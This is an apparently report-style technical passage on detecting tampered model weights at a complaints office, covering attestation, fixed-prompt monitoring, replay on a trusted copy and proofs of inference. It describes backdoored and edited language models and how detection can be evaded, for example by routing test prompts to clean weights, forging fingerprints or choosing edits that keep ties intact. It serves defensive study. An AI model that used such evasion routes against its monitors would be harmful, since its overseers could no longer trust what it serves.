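Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a scheme from OPAQUE, a company that runs AI systems in isolated hardware environments. The weights stay encrypted until the server proves it meets the model builder's conditions. The server first requests a single-use challenge, which stops it from replaying an old proof. The processor, and the GPU if the builder requires it, then sign a statement that ties the challenge to a measurement of the running program. If everything matches,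 the server receives the decryption key.

The server has to pass this test before it can decrypt the weights, so the measurement is evidence about the program at launch and cannot include the decrypted weights that later sit in GPU memory. If the measurement covers the contents of the office's container, a malicious library added after approval would change it, and the server would not receive the key. But if the library was already in the container when the office approved it, the measurement would match and the library could still alter the weights after loading.

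OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The public test suite is weaker evidence because its 91 checks use artificial data and skip the GPU's cryptographic verification. A signature can also be valid even if an attacker has extracted the signing key from the hardware, and researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips.

Attestation usually accompanies confidential computing, in which the hardware blocks outside programs from a protected area of memory. Jain and colleagues explain that confidential computing on NVIDIA's recent GPUs controls who can read the weights but does not encrypt them in GPU memory. It would hinder an intruder on the host, but not a library inside the protected area. They say that it adds a delay of roughly 10% to 20% and that most models run without it.

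An operator who uses attestation should ask the supplier which data each measurement covers and whether the server can repeat the measurement after loading the weights. A program inside the protected area could hash the loaded tensors and have the hardware sign the hash together with a new challenge. This would make the hash much harder to falsify, provided that the attestation covered the hashing program and nothing else in the protected area could interfere with it.

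## Testing the endpoint with fixed prompts

Checking weight files or GPU memory requires access to the server. The complaints office runs its own model, but an organisation that pays another company to run one often has access only to the endpoint. Such an organisation can still send test prompts, which are fixed inputs repeated at intervals to see whether the answers change. The office could use this check too, because a test prompt passes through the same tokenizer, weights and sampling code as a real letter.

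Comparing the text of replies is a weak test for tampering. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) describes two models, one 4.5 times the size of the other, that gave identical replies to 37.5% of test prompts. If different models agree this often, a model and a slightly altered version of it will agree even more often. More sensitive methods measure the probabilities behind a reply, look for prompts where a tiny change alters the reply, or collect many replies and compare their distribution.

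### Log probability tracking

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, together with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the method compares averages:

1. Send the prompt N times while the model is known to be sound, and N times later.
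2. List every token that appears in any of the results. If a result lacks one of these tokens, because the endpoint returns only the top few, give it the lowest log probability in that result.
3. Average each token's log probability over each batch.
4. Calculate the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages.

In symbols, the last step is:

S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here n is the number of tokens on the list, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the earlier and later batches.

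Suppose "urgent" and "routine" are the only tokens on the list. In the earlier example where the score for "urgent" falls from 6 to 5 and the label stays the same, the two tokens' averages change from −0.13 and −2.13 to −0.31 and −1.31, so S = (0.18 + 0.82) / 2 = 0.5.

Whether 0.5 is large depends on how much S varies by chance, which a permutation test estimates from the results. The test repeatedly pools all 2N results, splits them at random into two new groups of N and recalculates S. If the model has not changed, it should not matter which results came first, so the original S should resemble the shuffled values. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as the original value. If 3 of 1,000 shuffles reach 0.5, the p-value is 0.003.

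This test is useless with very small batches. Six results can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, and swapping the groups leaves S the same, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1. Twenty results can be split into two groups of ten in 184,756 ways.

The permutation test also assumes that conditions were otherwise the same for both batches. If one batch came from a quiet night and the other from a busy morning, different batch sizes on the server could shift the averages without any tampering. Chauvin and colleagues found a number of unexplained changes on commercial endpoints by comparing adjacent windows of 24 hourly results. They flagged a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The 0.5 in the example would be too small to count as a change under this cautious rule. An operator who has measured the normal variation on its own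 server could set a lower threshold.

The method needs an endpoint that returns log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, returned them. The office controls its own serving software, so it can turn log probabilities on.

### Tests on slightly altered models

To find out how small a change the method could detect, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. They made 290 altered models, 58 from each of five open-weight models with between 0.5 billion and 8 billion weights. They trained some versions further on 1 to 512 conversations, either directly or through a LoRA adapter. In others, they added random noise to every weight or pruned the model by setting a share of its weights to zero. They mixed the test prompts with simulated traffic to reproduce the numerical variation of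 a busy server.

Log probability tracking has been compared with two other methods. MMLU-ALG asks 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and compares the accuracy on each. Model Equality Testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced in 2025, collects 50-token replies to 25 prompts and counts the positions at which pairs of replies have different tokens. If replies from different endpoints differ more than replies from the same endpoint, the endpoints are probably running different models.

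| Method | AUC | 95% confidence interval | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| MMLU-ALG | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The costs assume OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices and one pass through the prompts every hour. The AUC figures come from batches of ten passes, so running a full batch every hour would cost ten times as much, or $1.40 a year for log probability tracking. The top two methods differ much more clearly in cost than in accuracy, since their AUC intervals overlap.

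An average AUC also depends on which changes the benchmark includes, and TinyChange ranges from barely altered models to models with all their weights removed. The smallest change each method could detect well is more informative. Log probability tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 on models with about 0.1% of their weights removed. MMLU-ALG reached the same AUC only when about 6% were removed, and Model Equality Testing only when 50% were.

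Adapter training was hard for every method to detect. Chauvin and colleagues suggest this is because it changes the weights so little. In a small Qwen model, one step of ordinary training moved the weights about 3,000 times as far as one step of adapter training, measured by the square root of the summed squared changes. Even 256 steps of adapter training moved them about as far as one ordinary step.

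### B3IT and tied tokens

Many endpoints return only text. For these, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) presents B3IT ("black-box border input tracking"). A border input is a prompt that leaves two or more tokens tied for the highest score.

Suppose two tokens have equal scores and the temperature is 0.01. That temperature makes any gap between the scores 100 times as large. With no gap, each token appears half the time. If a change to the weights then raises one score by 0.02, that token's probability becomes:

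P = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.02/0.01)) = 1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88

The split has moved from 50/50 to about 88/12, which a few dozen replies would probably reveal. At temperature 1, the same shift would give a split of 50.5/49.5, and the office would need about 40,000 replies before the difference reached two standard errors.

A prompt can't reveal a small shift in the logits if the model strongly prefers one next token. If that token's logit is 5 higher than any other, dividing by a temperature of 0.01 makes the gap 500. A shift of 0.02 in the original gap changes this to 498 or 502, and the model still outputs the same token every time.

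Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. When only two tokens matter, their formula reduces to:

signal-to-noise ratio = |d| × √(P(1 − P)) / T

Here d is the amount by which a small weight change alters the gap between the two scores, P is the probability of one of the tokens and T is the temperature. When the scores are tied, P is ½, so the ratio is |d| / 2T and grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. When they are not tied, P(1 − P) shrinks much faster than T, and the ratio falls to zero.

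Rounding makes exact ties between scores fairly common. In bfloat16, scores between 16 and 32 are spaced 0.125 apart, so two close scores often round to the same number. Numerical variation then determines which token is chosen, even at temperature 0. Rounding also makes real scores change less smoothly than the example scores. A change of 0.02 might disappear or move a score by a full 0.125.

If a server used the slower routines that make repeated runs identical, the outputs for border inputs would stop varying between runs at temperature 0. But the operator would have little need for border inputs, because any difference in log probabilities would then indicate a change in the model, software or hardware.

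B3IT finds border inputs by sending short prompts three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeping those that produce more than one first token. If two first tokens are equally likely, three tries produce both three-quarters of the time. In tests on nine models, B3IT found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs among 20,000 prompts per model. It recorded 50 replies to each border input as a reference, then used five of the inputs for each check, sending each one three times.

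In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues measured how far the share of each token had moved and averaged the result over the five inputs. Raising an alarm whenever a tied token failed to appear would give a false alarm in 76% of checks on an unaltered model, because with only three replies per input, an even tie produces the same token every time in a quarter of cases. If the ties are even, an unaltered model gives three identical replies to each of the five inputs in only about 1 in 1,000 checks, while a model whose ties have all broken does so in every check.

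On a wider range of TinyChange variants, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. A version of Model Equality Testing run at temperature 0 reached 0.61 for the same cost and 0.88 for $67. B3IT's AUC was still 0.87 for models with a single step of further training. These figures are not directly comparable with those in the table because the models and the sizes of the changes differed.

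The researchers found at least one border input on 102 of 131 commercial endpoints. Border inputs rarely carry over from one model to another, so an operator has to find new ones after each authorised update. An operator with several servers should also test each one separately. If one of ten servers ran altered weights, a shared endpoint might send it only one or two of a check's 15 requests.

### Stability Monitor

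Stability Monitor uses the same prompts for every endpoint and keeps them after an update. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe how it makes 800 short requests to produce what they call a fingerprint. It converts each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. It then compares the new embeddings with a baseline, one prompt at a time, using energy distance:

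D = 2 × (average distance between an old and a new reply) − (average distance between two old replies) − (average distance between two new replies)

Suppose a test prompt originally produces "urgent" 90% of the time and "routine" 10%, and the embeddings of the two words are one unit apart. After a change, the split is 50/50. An old reply and a new reply differ 50% of the time, two old replies 18% of the time, and two new replies 50% of the time. The energy distance is 2 × 0.5 − 0.18 − 0.5 = 0.32. If the split had stayed at 90/10, the energy distance would be zero.

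Stability Monitor adds up the distances for all the prompts and uses a permutation test to obtain a p-value. It then accumulates evidence with e-values, because raising an alarm whenever the p-value is below 0.01 would give about 88 false alarms a year with hourly checks.

An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the model has not changed. Large values are evidence of a change. One common way to convert a p-value is e = 1 / (2√p), which turns 0.01 into 5 and 1 into 0.5. If the checks are independent, a monitor can multiply their e-values. Three p-values of 0.01 give a product of 125, and each later p-value above 0.25 lowers it. If the model has not changed, the product has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100, however long monitoring continues.

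That guarantee does not automatically apply to Stability Monitor, which compares every new fingerprint with the same baseline. An unusual baseline would affect all the p-values, so multiplying them could overstate the evidence. Leshin and colleagues cite general work on e-values but do not give their own formula or alarm threshold.

They tested the monitor by changing a model on their own server while it took hourly fingerprints.

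| Change | Example | Fingerprints needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Qwen to Llama | 1 |
| Model version | Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B | 1 |
| Serving software | vLLM to Transformers | 1 |
| Numerical precision | 16-bit to 8-bit version of Qwen2.5-14B | 1 |
| Temperature | 0.7 to 0.6 | 18 |

The monitor reported each change once, with no false alarms before or after it. The small temperature change took 18 hours and 14,400 requests to detect, which shows that evidence too weak to justify an alarm in one hour can add up over a day. Five types of change are too few to establish how often the monitor would miss a change, and the experiment gives little idea of its false alarm rate over months of use.

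### Evidence on targeted edits

These tests mostly cover broad changes. TinyChange includes fine-tuning, adapters, noise and pruning, but no edits to a single fact. Chauvin and colleagues expect even an unrelated prompt such as "x" to detect changes, because most modifications affect all of a model's weights and training on one subject is known to change answers on others. ROME, the editing method described earlier, is designed to limit such side effects.

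One condition of B3IT's theorem is important for the same reason. The weight change must alter the gap between the tied scores, so that d in the formula is not zero. Chauvin and colleagues prove that this holds for almost every direction in which the weights could move, so a change in a random direction breaks the tie with probability 1, at least before rounding. But an editor chooses the direction and can pick one of the exceptions. This can happen even if the editor doesn't know the test prompts, since an edit that preserves the model's behavior on ordinary text may also preserve it on those prompts.

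None of the papers on the three methods tests an edit to one fact. The nearest tests of fixed prompts involve backdoors that researchers planted by fine-tuning. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ESF*, used a model's weights to design prompts whose replies were unusually sensitive to changes. For each prompt, they recorded the 50 most likely first tokens and treated any other first token as a sign of tampering. They trained five models on 5,000 examples, 500 of which taught the model to give a wrong answer after a trigger. With five prompts together, they detected at least 99.6% of the backdoored models, whether they had trained all the weights, the last three layers or an adapter.

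The prompts were probably detecting training in general rather than the backdoor, because clean training was about as easy to detect. When Bai and colleagues trained all the weights of the smallest Qwen model, a single prompt detected 95.2% of the clean versions and 92.2% of the backdoored ones. Their theory also assumes that changes to the weights are random and equally likely in every direction, which isn't true of a ROME edit.

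The adapter results look better than those on TinyChange partly because the changes were larger. Bai and colleagues trained on 5,000 examples, while TinyChange used at most 512, and their steps were up to ten times as large.

Specially designed prompts are much more sensitive than ordinary ones. *RESF* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested a related method on a small Qwen model with a backdoor. A single designed prompt detected the change in 89.4% of cases when all the weights had been trained, compared with 23.7% for an ordinary prompt. When an adapter had been trained instead, the figures were 42.3% and 14.2%. The office has its model's weights, so it could design such prompts, although producing 100 of them took about eight hours on two GPUs for a model of similar size.

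RESF also tries to distinguish tampering from a change in temperature, which Stability Monitor reports like any other change. A new temperature raises every token's probability to the same power and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 when the power is 2. If no single power can explain the new replies, something other than the temperature has probably changed.

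A dishonest provider could look for unusual test prompts and answer them with the original model. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (2026) reports that five methods based on sensitive prompts lost their advantage over ordinary inputs when a provider filtered for them. This is less of a concern for the office because an intruder there may be able to alter the weights without controlling how the server routes requests.

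Other recent methods have also not been tested on edits to single facts. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, where even its wrong answers can be consistent and distinctive. The method detected all 155 cases in which one model replaced another, with no false alarms in 16 controls. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares an endpoint with an authentic local copy. Its tests cover reduced precision, harmful fine-tuning, changed prompts and substituted models.

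*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) tests ROME edits directly, with classifiers that use a model's output probabilities to judge whether somebody has edited the fact in a prompt. For ROME edits to two older models, using only the ten highest probabilities instead of the top 1,000 lowered the F1 score, which reflects both missed edits and false alarms, by at most 1.5 points. Some endpoints return ten probabilities, but the classifiers check one fact at a time, so an operator would have to ask about the fact that had changed.

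Asking about a related fact may not be enough to detect an edit. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found that ROME and a similar method, MEMIT, suppress a model's original knowledge rather than overwrite it. They argue that this is why such edits fail to spread to related facts. An edited model might place the Space Needle in Paris but still give visiting advice that assumes it is in Seattle.

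### Prompts that never name the company

If none of the office's test prompts name the company, a test can pass correctly while 40 letters a day go to the wrong queue. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, make this limit explicit in a test that uses simple multiple-choice prompts. Its null hypothesis, the statement that the test tries to reject, is:

P(reply | x) at the endpoint = P(reply | x) at the trusted reference, for every x in Q

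Here x stands for a prompt and its settings, and Q is the set of test requests. The test needs 250 requests and costs between $0.003 and $0.048. The hypothesis covers only requests in Q, so an edit that affects only letters about the company leaves it true, however many times the office repeats the test.

An edit may also affect other prompts. The ROME edit in the earlier example changed the gap between the chosen letter's two scores by 6 points, and other inputs received a share of that change equal to their overlap. The table shows the effect on a test prompt with two tied tokens.

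| Overlap with the edited input | Change in the gap | S in log probability tracking | Split between tied tokens at temperature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50/50 |
| 0.1% | 0.006 | 0.003 | 65/35 |
| 1.6% (1/64) | 0.09 | 0.05 | Almost 100/0 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 100/0 |

At an overlap of 1/64, typical of two random directions, the average log probability moves by only 0.05. Numerical variation might hide that change, but the tie breaks almost completely, so B3IT might detect a targeted edit through prompts unrelated to the company.

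B3IT could still miss tampering. ROME limits an edit's effect on common kinds of text, later layers can dampen the remaining effect, and rounding can remove a very small shift. A backdoor may have even less effect on prompts without its trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, in theory, some backdoors are impossible to find efficiently by querying a model alone. Researchers would have to run B3IT on models edited with ROME and similar methods to learn how often ordinary edits break ties.

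Using real letters as test prompts improves the odds of detection only slightly. The edit affects 40 of the office's 10,000 daily letters, so a random set of 25 has about a 10% chance of including an affected letter. A set of 100 has a 33% chance, and the office would need about 750 letters for a 95% chance. A known-answer document, a test letter with a label fixed in advance, could reveal the fault, but only if someone had written one about this company.

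Repeating the same prompts does not help if none of them covers the subject affected by the tampering. If the office sent the same 25 letters every hour for a year, it would make 219,000 requests, and the altered model could label every one correctly. With 25 new letters each day, the office would have a 95% chance of including an affected one within about 30 days. But new letters have no earlier answers to compare against, so the office would need another way to find out how the approved model would have labeled them.

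## Re-running real requests on a trusted copy

The complaints office can check the server's labels by replay, which means running past requests again on a trusted copy and comparing the results with the server's answers. The trusted copy is a verified copy of the approved model running on a separate machine, so it shows how the approved model would have labelled each new letter. The office doesn't have to guess which company an intruder might target, because the day's real letters already include the 40 relevant ones.

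### Scoring a served answer

For each letter, the office records the exact tokens the server received, the tokens it returned, the temperature and other sampling settings, and the random seed. It then joins the input and answer into one sequence and runs the trusted copy on it in a single pass. A language model scores the candidates for each position using only the tokens before it, so one pass gives the scores for every token of the answer. Karvonen and colleagues note that a model often processes text three to five times as fast this way as when it generates an answer token by token. The time saved depends on the answer's length, from almost none for a one-word label to a lot for a long summary.

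Feeding in the served answer also stops small differences from spreading. The copy always continues from the served tokens, so each position can be compared separately.

Token-DiFR, the method Karvonen and colleagues propose, also takes account of chance in the choice of tokens. Many serving programs, including vLLM, choose a token by adding random noise to every score and taking the highest total. The seed determines the noise, so the trusted copy can add exactly the same noise to its own scores. The Token-DiFR score is then the gap between two totals:

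δ = (ℓ[v] + T × g[v]) − (ℓ[s] + T × g[s])

Here ℓ is the trusted copy's score for a token, g is the noise and T is the temperature. The token v has the highest total on the trusted copy, and s is the token the server returned. If v and s are the same token, δ is zero. Token-DiFR caps very large gaps at a fixed maximum.

Suppose the trusted copy gives "urgent" a score of 6 and "routine" a score of 4, at temperature 1. If the noise is 0.2 for "urgent" and 2.5 for "routine", the totals are 6.2 and 6.5. "Routine" is then the correct output, even though the model gave it only a 12% chance, and serving it gives a δ of zero. If the noise for "routine" is 1.1 instead, its total is 5.1, and serving it gives a δ of 1.1. Without the seed, the office couldn't tell these cases apart. At temperature 0 there is no noise, so the office doesn't need the seed, and serving "routine" gives a δ of 6 − 4 = 2.

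If the server restricts the model to the two allowed labels, the trusted copy has to apply the same restriction. Karvonen and colleagues did not test the method on servers that do this.

### Calibrating the threshold

Numerical variation produces some gaps even without tampering. To learn how large they usually are, the office generates answers with the approved model on trusted hardware, replays them and records the scores. It then sets a threshold that few of these scores exceed.

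Karvonen and colleagues did this with three models of 8 to 30 billion weights and 2,000 chat prompts. When they replayed Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on matching GPUs, about 99% of tokens were identical. The copy's sampling settings would have excluded 0.04% of tokens. Among the rest, about one in 10,000 had a gap above 1.93. If the office's model behaved similarly, a gap of 2 on even a single label would be unusual.

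Karvonen and colleagues report that over 98% of tokens matched across their tests. They detected 4-bit quantisation, which stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. When limited to thresholds with a false alarm rate below 1%, the method needed about 1,000 tokens to do as well on the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. It needs this many because even the 4-bit models chose the same token as the original 92% to 93% of the time, so most tokens give no evidence.

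Different GPUs weaken the separation. When Qwen3-30B-A3B ran on one type of NVIDIA GPU and the trusted copy on another, 97% of tokens matched. With a different serving program, the figure was 95%, lower than the 96% for a version that stored its KV cache at reduced precision. An unaltered model can therefore match the trusted copy less closely than a degraded one does, if its serving software differs from the copy's. The office should run its trusted copy on the same type of GPU and the same software versions as the production server.

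The standard text around each request has to match too. Karvonen and colleagues replayed answers from five public services that offer Llama 3.1 8B, at temperature 0 so that they needed no seeds. Two services scored close to the precision they advertised, and three diverged more. Two of those three used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference.

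### Replaying the office's letters

If the office replays a random share f of its letters, the chance of including at least one of the 40 affected letters is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)⁴⁰

| Share replayed | Letters per day | Chance of including an affected letter in a day | In a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 4% | 24% |
| 1% | 100 | 33% | 94% |
| 5% | 500 | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 99% | Almost 100% |

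Replaying 1% of letters would therefore catch at least one wrong label on 33% of days, and replaying 5% would do so on 87%. These figures assume that the trusted copy scores "urgent" well above "routine" for each affected letter. If it scored "urgent" at 5.1 and "routine" at 4.9, the office might dismiss a served "routine" as numerical variation because the gap is only 0.2.

The office can probably replay every letter. A 500-token letter comes to about 600 tokens with the system prompt. At two operations per weight per token, reading it takes 9.6 trillion operations, or 12 milliseconds on a GPU as fast as the office's. All 10,000 letters would take two minutes at full speed, and perhaps ten in practice. Sampling is more useful for a service with millions of requests a day, a much larger model or long answers.

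An operator that samples letters should choose them after the server has answered. If the choice were made earlier, a compromised server with access to it could use the original weights for those letters and the altered ones for the rest. The record of each answer should also come from a separate machine, such as the gateway that passes labels to the office's software, so that an intruder on the server can't rewrite it.

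### Why an average can hide a wrong label

If the office replays 100 letters, and 99 have a gap of zero while one has a gap of 2, the average gap is 0.02. The unaltered Qwen3-30B-A3B had the same average when it ran on a different GPU type from the trusted copy, so an alarm based on the average might have to be set too high to flag this batch, even though one of its labels is wrong.

Averages work well for broad changes, which shift many tokens slightly, but for a targeted edit the office should look at the largest gap in the batch. Karvonen and colleagues tested a similar idea on a simulated fault that, for 1% of tokens, picked at random between the model's two highest-scoring options. On Qwen3-30B-A3B with mixed GPU types, the average gap failed to reveal the fault. When they set every gap below the 99.99th percentile to zero before averaging, the AUC rose to 1.0 with 10,000 tokens.

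The cap on large gaps can cause the same problem. Karvonen and colleagues found that a cap at the 99.9th percentile of ordinary scores generally works well for detecting quantisation. For Llama 3.1 8B that percentile is 0.12, so the cap would cut the wrong label's gap from 2 to 0.12. They recommend a much higher cap for rare faults. An operator can calculate several versions of the score from one replay with almost no extra computation, and use one to detect broad changes and another to detect isolated errors.

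### Adding up evidence across letters

Small gaps can become convincing if they occur more often than they used to. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, add up this evidence from one replay to the next by multiplying e-values. They designed their detector for compromised servers that leak data through their choice of tokens. Its detection rates therefore don't carry over to altered weights, but an operator can apply the same calculation to any excess of mismatches:

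1. Replay answers from a period when the server was known to be sound. Use them to choose several thresholds for the gap between the trusted copy's two leading tokens.
2. Replay a fresh set of such answers. For each threshold, count the answers with at least one mismatch where the gap was that wide, and calculate a cautious upper limit, q, for the normal rate.
3. Start the evidence for each threshold at 1. After each new answer, multiply it by 1 + λ(A − q), where A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The number λ controls how strongly the evidence reacts, and its value can depend only on earlier answers.
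4. Average the evidence across the thresholds, and raise an alarm if it reaches 200.

If mismatches are no more common than the limit q, each multiplier is an e-value, so the evidence has at most a 0.5% chance of ever reaching 200. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for the chance that they set q too low, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1%.

Counting answers with any mismatch would be a weak test, because 41% to 87% of harmless answers from the four models tested contained at least one. Wide gaps are much rarer. On harmless traffic, the detector raised no false alarms in 1,000 resampled sequences of 250 answers for each model. An older rule that raised an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous flagged at least 98% of such sequences.

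The office would need more calibration data than the 125 answers these limits came from. Even if none of the 125 answers contained a wide-gap mismatch, q would be about 5.6% at the researchers' confidence level. An edit that affects 0.4% of letters would never exceed that. With a single threshold, the office could lower q to 0.1% by replaying about 5,300 letters from a sound period and finding no mismatches.

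Suppose the office then fixes λ at 3. Each wide-gap mismatch multiplies the evidence by about 4, and every other letter multiplies it by 0.997. If 0.4% of letters have the wrong label, the evidence typically reaches 200 after about 2,100 replays. That takes three weeks if the office replays 1% of its letters, four days at 5%, and about five hours at 100%. Staff can read a letter with a gap of 2 without waiting for the alarm.

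The 1% bound holds only while the model, hardware, software and mix of letters resemble those used for calibration. A product recall that brought in hundreds of borderline complaints could raise the mismatch rate without any tampering, and the office would have to recalibrate.

### Comparing the model's internal values

A token that matches has a Token-DiFR score of zero even if the numbers behind it have changed. In the earlier example, where an edit lowers the score for "urgent" from 6 to 5, the label still matches. The office could detect the change by saving the log probabilities of both labels and comparing them with those from the replay. Karvonen and colleagues describe an existing method, LOGIC, that makes this comparison for the 20 most likely tokens.

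Activation-DiFR compares activations, the internal values from which the model calculates its scores. The production server multiplies its list of several thousand activations, a, by a random matrix P with only a few rows, and saves the short result as a fingerprint, f = Pa. The trusted copy does the same with its own activations during the replay. The method then uses the distance between the two fingerprints to measure how much the activations differ. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so a few numbers are enough to show that the full lists differ.

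Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens. Detecting a KV cache with reduced precision took up to 20 tokens on Qwen3-30B-A3B. At eight bytes per letter, a day's fingerprints would take up 80 kilobytes. The method might also detect a targeted edit from its faint effect on unrelated letters, but Karvonen and colleagues did not test either of their methods on edits to single facts.

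Fingerprints have two weaknesses, so token scores are also necessary. Fingerprints don't cover the final choice of token, so faulty code could turn correct activations into the wrong label. An intruder with a clean copy of the weights could also run any text through it and submit the resulting fingerprints.

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) avoids running the whole model a second time. The server first sends a commitment, a short code that fixes its internal values for a request without revealing them. The checker then picks some values from some of the layers. The server must reveal those values and their inputs, and the checker recomputes each value from the approved weights. Because the commitment came first, the server can't adjust its values to suit the checker's choices.

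On a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights, this added 98.6 milliseconds to a 10-second request on the server, and checking took 12 milliseconds without a GPU. At those speeds, covering all the office's letters would take 16 minutes of server time and two minutes of checking per day. TensorCommitments detected 96% of the attacks in its main test, while TOPLOC, an older method that fingerprints only the last layer, detected 83%. In some tests, Baser and colleagues altered the weights. When they added noise, median detection was 12% higher than with TOPLOC. When they replaced weight matrices with simpler low-rank approximations, TensorCommitments detected 92% of cases and TOPLOC 73%.

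A narrow edit is harder to find because the checker examines only some of the values. Baser and colleagues give a lower limit for the chance of detecting a faulty request:

P(detection) ≥ p × [1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ]

Here p is the chance that the checker picks a particular altered layer, ρ is the share of that layer's values with errors beyond the allowed tolerance, and k is the number of values it samples there. An edit to one matrix makes only that layer's calculation wrong, since later layers process the altered result correctly. With p = 0.25, ρ = 0.1 and k = 20, the checker has a 22% chance of detecting the edit from one affected letter. If the office checked every letter and chose the layers afresh each time, it would almost certainly detect at least one of the 40 affected letters. For the other 9,960, the error would probably fall within the tolerance.

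*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) takes a similar approach, checking randomly chosen paths through the calculation against the true weights. In one test, an attack that altered the true model's output without using a substitute model failed.

### What the office has to keep and protect

Replay can't reveal tampering that also affects the trusted copy. If both machines load the same altered file, their labels match. The office should therefore check the copy's files against the signed manifest and keep the copy where someone with access to the production server can't change it. Running the same software on both machines makes the comparison more accurate, but a malicious library could then alter both models in the same way, so the office needs to verify the libraries separately.

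Replay also misses faults that the approved model already had, such as those from poisoned training data, because both machines then give the same wrong label.

The office has to keep each letter until the replay, and complaints often contain personal details. Replaying every day lets the office delete most letters quickly. If it keeps a sample for several weeks and a wrong label turns up, it can replay the older letters to estimate when the tampering began.

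### Proofs for customers who cannot replay

Customers of closed models can't use these replay methods because they don't have the weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that they also lack the sampling seed and the full text given to the model, which may include hidden instructions. The provider can still replay its own traffic, but customers then have to trust its report.

A cryptographic proof of inference would remove the need for that trust. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights and attaches to each answer a proof that those weights produced it. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the customer can check it without learning the weights. A server with altered weights could not produce a valid proof for a wrong answer.

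Such proofs have become much faster but still take a lot of computation. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) covers a system that Anthropic developed with several partners. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) compares FlashProve with an earlier system, VerInf. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a non-zero-knowledge proof meant for open-weight models.

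| System | Model | Time to produce proofs | Time to check a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 803 seconds per request | 4 seconds |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens | Not reported |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | About 9 seconds per 1,000 tokens | 17 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds |

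FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving, and Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. At that price, proofs for 10,000 such requests a day would cost $640.

Both systems prove the output of a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, so the provider has to serve that version. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5 chose the same next token as the ordinary 16-bit model at 86.3% of positions. According to Infobae, FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, works only on mixture-of-experts models and does not cover random sampling.

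Song's FlashProve-Next works with ordinary serving software and reduces the work by proving only a random sample of the calculation. Its guarantee is suited to detecting large substitutions, such as a provider secretly using a cheaper model. At the default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong on every answer and still pass. Editing a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in the office's model would change about 0.2% of the weights, far too few for the guarantee to cover.

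## Finding wrong labels and distorted summaries in a document pipeline

Replay can show the complaints office that a label differs from the one the approved model gives, but it can't show that the label is wrong for the letter. Other checks start from the documents and need no copy of the weights, so customers of closed models can use them too.

A document pipeline makes wrong labels hard to notice. The label "routine" passes format validation even when the letter is urgent. Staff read letters labeled urgent first and may not open one labeled routine for weeks. The office may never learn the correct label, because a person who gives up on a complaint leaves no record that it was urgent. Meanwhile, the queue software sets a deadline from the unverified label, the monthly report counts it, and the office may train its next model on it.

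People may not know that a model sorts their letters. The UK's benefits department uses a tool called Whitemail to scan documents and find vulnerable people who need faster help (Toth, 2025, *AI use for welfare system in doubt as scale of DWP setbacks*). According to an internal assessment, people whose letters Whitemail scans "do not need to know about their involvement".

### Counting labels

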